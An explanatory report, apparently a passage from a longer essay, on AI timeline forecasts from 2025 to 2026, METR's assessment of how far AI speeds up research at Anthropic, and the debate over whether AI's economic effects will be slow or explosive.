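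Once coding is automated, the model estimates how quickly AI acquires research taste, and therefore when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives. This depends on how good the AI's taste already is when it automates coding, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research. The last stage covers self-improvement after the SAR arrives. In 38% of the December simulations, better research taste alone was enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. With the median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so rapid progress also required more computing power.

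Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the curve had too much influence on the result. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reported that one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative that doesn't use time horizons and has eight parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33.

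In his model, *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If the automated tasks take almost no time, people can concentrate on the rest, and research labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. Automating half the tasks therefore doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The share rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows. In the middle of Kwa's range, a 17-fold increase in effective compute raises *f* from 50% to 73%, which multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks by about 2.7. Going from 50% to 99%, a ratio of 99 to one, takes 4.6 such increases, or about 500,000-fold growth in effective compute.

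Kwa assumes that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, if AI could do half the tasks in January 2026, it would reach 99% around early 2031. Kwa's full simulation starts with a somewhat lower share and slows the growth of computing power after 2029, but it also lets automation speed up research. Its median is 2032.

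Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim to base on a model he built and wrote up in about 15 hours. He took his parameter values partly from other timeline models, so its agreement with them does little to confirm it. He also doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. But he showed that an early date doesn't depend on the length of tasks AI can complete growing faster than exponentially.

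### Four sets of dates in 16 months

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems automate coding and then AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues set it in the year they considered most likely, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that their timelines differed. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the phase of rapid self-improvement, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The others had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they considered plausible.

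The forecasting model behind it dated a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. With Eli Lifland's median parameter values and superexponential growth, the old model gave January 2027. The December 2025 model, also with his median values, gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to these changes:

- about two years came from reducing the effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated;
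- about one year came from new parameter estimates, partly because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected;
- about one year came from projecting slower growth in the leading lab's computing power and staff;
- about one year came from including computing power for experiments, which the old model had ignored.

The largest change mostly corrected mistakes. The old model had assumed that doubling research effort would double the rate of progress indefinitely, even though improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would contribute to progress along the way. The Independent reported that the model's date for superintelligence had moved to 2034. Less than a year of that shift came from progress being slower than the group had expected, though a reader could easily have taken the report to mean that AI progress had stalled.

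In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier, this time mainly because of new data. METR's revised task set showed a faster trend, new models stayed on it, and both forecasters shortened their doubling times, Lifland to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier.

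In its August update, the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and added two other ways to estimate the date. It prefers to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of this method extrapolates the uplift minus 1.

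Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The current uplift is disputed. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff reported 4 in a survey, but may well have overestimated. Starting from 1.2 delays Kokotajlo's date by about a year, to May 2029.

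The other new method extrapolates revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. It requires guessing how much a company would be earning when it reached the automated coder milestone.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for each method and all three feed into the same larger model. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his own parameter values.

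The table gives each person's median, adjusted for what the models leave out. Brendan Halstead published his first forecast in August 2026. The charts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also show how uncertain these forecasts are. Kokotajlo's forecast reaches a 90% chance of an automated coder in April 2030, and Lifland's reaches 90% in October 2070.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
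|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | No forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | No forecast |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

### Grading the scenario

The group also compares *AI 2027* with actual events. In April 2026 it estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would mean an automated coder in 2028. By August its estimate had risen to 70–90%, and a pace of 75% would mean an automated coder in mid-2027.

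These percentages average different kinds of progress. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. On the group's own estimates, the uplift to AI research was 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, while revenue was at 80%. A reply from the forecasters' side pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is a fair answer on commercial demand, but the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research, where progress had been furthest behind. The group says the 17% figure came partly from lowering its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario was published.

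The scenario's predictions of individual events got mixed grades. Its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. It also put the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, and a later analysis found a gap of about seven months. But China's government did not merge its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, and the group no longer thinks the leading labs are as secure as OpenBrain was in the scenario. The scenario's largest quantitative error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

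### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They inferred from this assessment that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

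All the authors now expect an SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

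They support the SAR forecast with five simple models and a restricted version of their main one.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
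| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improvement through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The six methods share much of their evidence, so their similar results are less persuasive than they look. Several depend on what Anthropic or its staff report about the company's own work. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute. The February date comes from the small minority of simulations that matched the new estimate. The model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance, so those simulations may have matched it for the wrong reasons. If the simulations must also match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moves later.

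Lifland and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, warned of possible errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had been wrong. However, most of the simple models leave out how further automation would speed up progress, so they could be too conservative.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were only now reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

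Naam's data on slow growth in real tasks comes from OpenAI and Google, while the November forecast is based mainly on Anthropic, which he says has not released comparably detailed figures. Anthropic may be progressing faster. The two sides may also be measuring different things, since AI could speed up a lab's research considerably while still failing at most long, messy tasks. Comparable data from all three companies would do more to settle the disagreement than another extrapolation.

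### Making a two-year plan

These revisions matter less for a ten-year plan than for a two-year one. In August 2026, before the latest update, Halstead already gave an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. The answer to whether AI could take over most AI research within a decade changed little across the revisions, although the long tail in Lifland's forecast left real room for doubt.

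Suppose a research lead began a two-year safety project in December 2025. Lifland then gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032, so the chance of one arriving before the project ended in December 2027 was a little over 10%. Eleven months later, he thought SAR, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development. The project had looked very likely to finish in time, but under the new forecast it would probably finish too late, even if it stayed on schedule.

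The opposite mistake was just as possible. Someone who relied on the fastest version of the *AI 2027* model in spring 2025 would have expected a superhuman coder by January 2027 and rejected any two-year project. In December the group moved that date back five years, mostly because it had found errors in its model.

A forecast that can move by several years between updates is a poor basis for approving or cancelling a two-year plan outright, but it is more useful for deciding how to arrange the work. A team that would otherwise publish everything at the end could aim for a usable method or tool within six months, then decide at each new stage whether to continue. This is somewhat less efficient if AI arrives late, but it gives the lab something it can use if AI arrives early. If a project produces nothing until its final month, the team has to justify the whole risk at the start. On Mowshowitz's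 view, a project of that kind begun in November 2026 would probably finish after the first SAR, unless companies or governments slowed AI down.

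## METR's 2026 assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 revision relied mainly on an investigation in which METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, working out how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. The shortest timelines depend on AI speeding up AI research, and most of the earlier evidence about this had come from AI companies themselves.

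### The feedback loop

In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI helps produce the next one sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that, under some economic models, automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

But researchers tend to use up the easy improvements first, so each doubling of AI's ability takes more work than the last. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next.

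In the invented example below, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The columns differ only in how much each doubling speeds up research.

| Doubling | No speed-up | Research becomes 1.25 times as fast | Research becomes 1.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 18 months | 14.4 months | 10 months |
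| Third | 27 months | 17.3 months | 8.3 months |
| Fourth | 40.5 months | 20.7 months | 6.9 months |
| All four | About 98 months | About 64 months | About 37 months |

With a factor of 1.25, the feedback loop weakens and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, as in the AI Futures Model's median settings. AI still cuts the total time by a third. With a factor of 1.8, the loop strengthens and doublings keep getting faster until a constraint the example leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, slows progress.

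After three doublings in the fading loop, research is almost twice as fast as it would be without AI, but progress is still slowing. So a large speed-up from AI doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. A rising pace of progress is better evidence, but companies also hire people and buy computing power, which can raise the pace without AI.

### What Anthropic had measured itself

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

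Thomas Kwa still thought the figure was informative. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good as pre-2025 code and no more verbose, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. For illustration, if coding and everything else matter equally, and research output is the square root of their product, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times as much research. Kwa presented the conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagreed with it.

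In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge how much AI speeds up their work.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. The low estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 come from a trial that METR (2026) described in February. In it, 57 open-source developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR found that this method became less reliable as more developers came to depend on AI. Even a perfect trial would only measure how much time AI saves on a task, which may differ greatly from how much faster a company improves its models.

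### What METR saw and found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and describes work done between 12 August and 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes passages from it that list what Anthropic provided, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them.

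METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so it could include models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

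Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-off jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed, but that this is much harder to argue once the later unreleased models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the unreleased models also explain why the figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model.

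The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR also warned that Anthropic's progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. AI progress has also sped up before for reasons other than AI's help with research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

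METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most project staff thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe these as tasks that software or a language model can grade, and report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" ones. The estimate could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and noted that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

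### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

That 80% is a subjective estimate, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

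METR's rounded figures give roughly the number that the AI Futures Project used. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast. Two divided by 1.2 is about 1.7, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The 1.7 in the Haiku documentation is a different quantity, because it measures the whole acceleration, whatever caused it. If AI's share stays at 80%, a total acceleration of 1.3 implies an AI speedup of about 1.2, and a total of 3 implies about 2.1.

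Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% share because researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train finished models. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%.

He illustrates the argument with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work done by AI, and compute is the computing power used for research. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

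METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute Tadepalli's argument, because experiments are a separate use of computing power. But the argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, and outsiders can't easily check what it did. AI's share also depends on what would have happened without AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI is indirectly responsible for what that computing power contributed too.

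The distinction still matters for forecasting because a loop that needs twice the computing power for each doubling of research speed is limited by how quickly the company can buy and install chips, however good its AI researchers become.

The most dramatic figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. In October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain differs from the company's.

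Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with the same research compute would make software progress about four times as fast. That is still above the top of METR's range, so either staff overestimated their own gains or much of the extra work did little to improve the models.

### Whether the next round will be faster

Before the assessment, METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely because progress runs into diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Something else would have to grow remarkably fast to speed progress up. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that even faster acceleration was a significant risk.

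The analysis of bottlenecks bears most directly on whether the loop will grow or fade, but its evidence is the hardest to check. METR said its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its conclusion. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted this analysis. The 12-month period is also short, so a shortage of chips or good research ideas in 2028 would be compatible with METR's findings and could still move a forecast by years.

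People were still directing the work. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post.

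This could be a reason to expect slower or faster growth. In Kwa's simple timelines model, each doubling of productivity requires automating half the tasks people still do. If the remaining tasks need good judgement about what to try next, the second doubling could be much harder than the first. On the other hand, people are a bottleneck that AI could remove, and Anthropic reached its current pace before that had happened.

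### Anthropic's threshold and its reply

In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 is the early-warning threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

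In its companion assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who built Bio Anchors and now works at METR, read the new evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

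Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold speed-up from a 2.03-fold one. When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, a company with a threshold of exactly 2 also has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. If it waits until it is confident the speed-up is above 2, it could act months late. If its rule is to act as soon as 2 is plausible, it should have acted by August.

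METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Readers have more reason to trust METR than they would a paid consultant. According to KSL, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies do give it access to their models and free usage.

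McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Although he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious because publishing ways to speed up research could worsen the problem METR was investigating. However, it less clearly justifies redacting a figure such as the growth in research compute, which would help settle the dispute over AI's share without revealing any technique.

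On 5 November McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering how fast it is progressing, where it stands relative to its safety policy, and new security measures. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### What the sceptics can still argue

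The argument that frontier progress has stayed on its earlier trend is now weaker, at least for Anthropic, because it depends on models the public can see. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the acceleration shows up only when the graph includes internal models. An outside observer who saw no acceleration in September may have read the public data correctly but been wrong about progress inside the company.

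METR's assessment has little bearing on Ramez Naam's main evidence, which is the length of tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. METR studied Anthropic and used an index of tasks that are easy to check. Its interviews offer some evidence against Naam, since researchers said AI had changed which experiments they tried, but the interviews don't show how long a project AI can finish without help.

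METR lists an August 2026 note in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have sped them up. This test is useful because it counts discoveries whether or not they resemble benchmark tasks. Anthropic's index can't replace it, because a company can double its rate of progress on graded problems long before outside scientists start making more discoveries.

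In July, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill also discussed a new paper that models whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. Models of this kind require an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research now, which METR's assessment provides. They also require an estimate of how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find, but METR could report only that it had seen no strong diminishing returns so far. In the invented example, even the faster loop would fade if each doubling took twice as much work instead of 1.5 times as much.

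## "AI as normal technology": the case for slow effects

METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this finding concerns research inside one company. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI is transformative only if it changes the whole economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this will take decades however quickly the models improve.

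### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor first made the argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected that change on the scale of electricity still sounds fairly abnormal. That is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't affect the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about how soon that will happen and whether people will stay in control.

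They divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages:

1. Invention produces better methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns those methods into products that people can use, such as coding agents.
3. Adoption begins when people and firms decide to use the products.
4. Adaptation, or diffusion in the full sense, changes how firms organise work, whom they hire and what the law allows.

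The first stage currently progresses on a timescale of months. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

*AI as normal technology* uses electricity as its main precedent. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. It summarizes work by the economic historian Paul David, who found that factories took about forty years to electrify. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* explains that the real gains required a separate motor for each machine, which let owners arrange the floor around the flow of materials instead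 of a central shaft.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because companies can use a language model over the internet without rebuilding a factory. A new firm can also organise itself around AI from its first day, and AI might even help older firms redesign their work. But getting the technology faster doesn't remove obstacles such as liability, regulation and staff agreements. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes the head of the freight company Flexport, who asked a large European logistics firm how it was using AI. The firm told him that German works councils prevented it from using any.

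Some of the delay may also come from the technology itself. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described two systems that both score 70% on a benchmark. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. The other fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so somebody has to check all its work. His team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability separately from accuracy in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

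The argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) suggests that anyone who adopted its view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. By the same logic, an impressive new model doesn't refute that view. In the keynote, however, Narayanan said the framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

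Narayanan returned to that possibility in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing. He replied that even complete automation of tasks wouldn't cause a sudden break, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify precisely. He discussed the wider case on 9 October in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, four weeks before METR published its assessment.

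### How one slow task limits output

Economists have a separate reason to expect slow effects. Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on each report, nine of them on research and drafting and one on questioning the client in person. If AI makes the research and drafting instant, the consultant can produce ten reports in the time that one used to take. Further improvements in AI's research or drafting won't raise that number, because each report still requires an hour with the client.

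If a share *f* of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *f*) times its old level. Kwa's model of AI research uses the same formula.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Most that output can become |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times |
| Half | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| All of it | No limit from labour |

The formula assumes that the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. If clients would accept a report without the interview, the limit would disappear. The consultant will reach the limit only if clients want ten times as many reports and the interviews don't get longer.

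Narayanan applies similar reasoning to software. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. So instant coding would raise output by at most half, and by less if the other work expands, as he thinks it is.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects such human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect on economic growth to about half a percentage point a year, raising it from roughly 2% to 2.5%, according to the summary of a talk in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After ten years, the economy would be about 5% larger than without that increase.

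But bottlenecks don't by themselves imply slow growth. If AI made 90% of all work instant, output could still grow tenfold. That would take 78 years at 3% annual growth but about nine years at 30%, so the economy could grow explosively for most of a decade before reaching the limit. A limit on output implies slow growth only if AI will take over far less than 90% of the work or will take it over slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages are an argument that it will happen slowly.

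### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the recent rate and would double output in under three years instead of over twenty. His argument starts from the fact that firms can build more machines but not more workers. Adding machines to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns, because eventually nobody is free to operate them.

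If AI could do everything workers do, firms could increase their labour force by buying chips and robots. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers would roughly double output, and the owners could reinvest the proceeds to double both again. Some AI workers would also do research, which would make the others more productive. If research raised output per machine by 10% with each doubling, and the economy kept reinvesting the same share of its output, each doubling would take about 9% less time than the last. Growth would accelerate until something else ran short.

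Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tested this argument against nine objections in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but they were too uncertain about regulation and physical bottlenecks to be highly confident in it.

The two sides disagree about that condition. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute is about whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, and has yet to hear a good reason why it wouldn't. This matters so much because, as the table shows, going from 99% to 100% removes the limit, while any increase that stops short of 100% only raises it.

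It would be a mistake to stop there, though, because full ability isn't enough for a fast transition.

 

Explosive growth also needs factories to produce chips, robots and power stations fast enough, and governments and customers to let AI do the work. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials can need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and where being better at designing drugs doesn't make patients respond any sooner.

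Erdil's own median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). So someone can find explosive growth plausible and still think it will more likely than not begin more than ten years from now.

### What firms and workers have done so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031. But the survey doesn't measure how much work firms do with AI, so a shop that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated a department. According to older figures in Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, about 40% of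 American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. These figures are self-reported, and attributing profit to one technology is difficult, but they fit a long delay between adopting AI and benefiting from it.

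The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Narayanan's rough estimate predicts almost the same increase in releases. If coding is a third of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 79% as long, and output rises by 27%. The match is partly luck, since 180% was the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as faster work. The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads is harder for an optimist to explain, because it suggests that users gained little from the additional releases.

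AI may already be affecting young workers' employment. In the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. Observer (2026) cites the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's figure of 5.7% unemployment among recent graduates at the end of 2025, against 4.4% overall, and attributes the weak entry-level job market to AI. The unemployment gap alone can't show that AI is the cause, since a general slowdown in hiring also hurts people looking for their first job. Narayanan says that in every case he and Kapoor examined of software layoffs attributed to AI, the company was under financial pressure and had a reason to blame AI.

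These figures suggest that AI has spread slowly so far, but they describe AI that still needs a person to direct and check it, and are much weaker evidence about a system that could take over a whole job. Revenue gives an earlier warning of rapid change. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was about $100 billion in July 2026, less than a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass $10 trillion, close to a tenth of today's world output, in a little over four years. Growth like that couldn't continue for long without the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades, so a few more years of it would be strong evidence against their view.

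### Doubts about the technology

Other sceptics think the models themselves will fall short. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI has to learn how the physical world works, not just how people describe it, and has founded a lab to build systems that do.

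Language models have since produced results that few people expected. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. If the proof holds up, it is strong evidence against any low limit on what these models can work out. It is weaker evidence against LeCun, since mathematics requires no understanding of physical objects. But AI research is also done mostly on computers, so LeCun could be right about robots and household tasks and an automated AI researcher could still arrive just as soon.

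Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He said the missing abilities included continual learning, which would let a system keep what it learns on the job. Narayanan sees a related gap in that today's models, unlike people, don't improve their understanding of a problem while working on it. Since that interview, METR's 50% time horizon has risen from about three hours to at least 16, but completing longer tasks doesn't show that a model can learn from experience. Patel, by contrast, predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Even Karpathy's forecast puts AGI at about 2035, which is within the next ten years.

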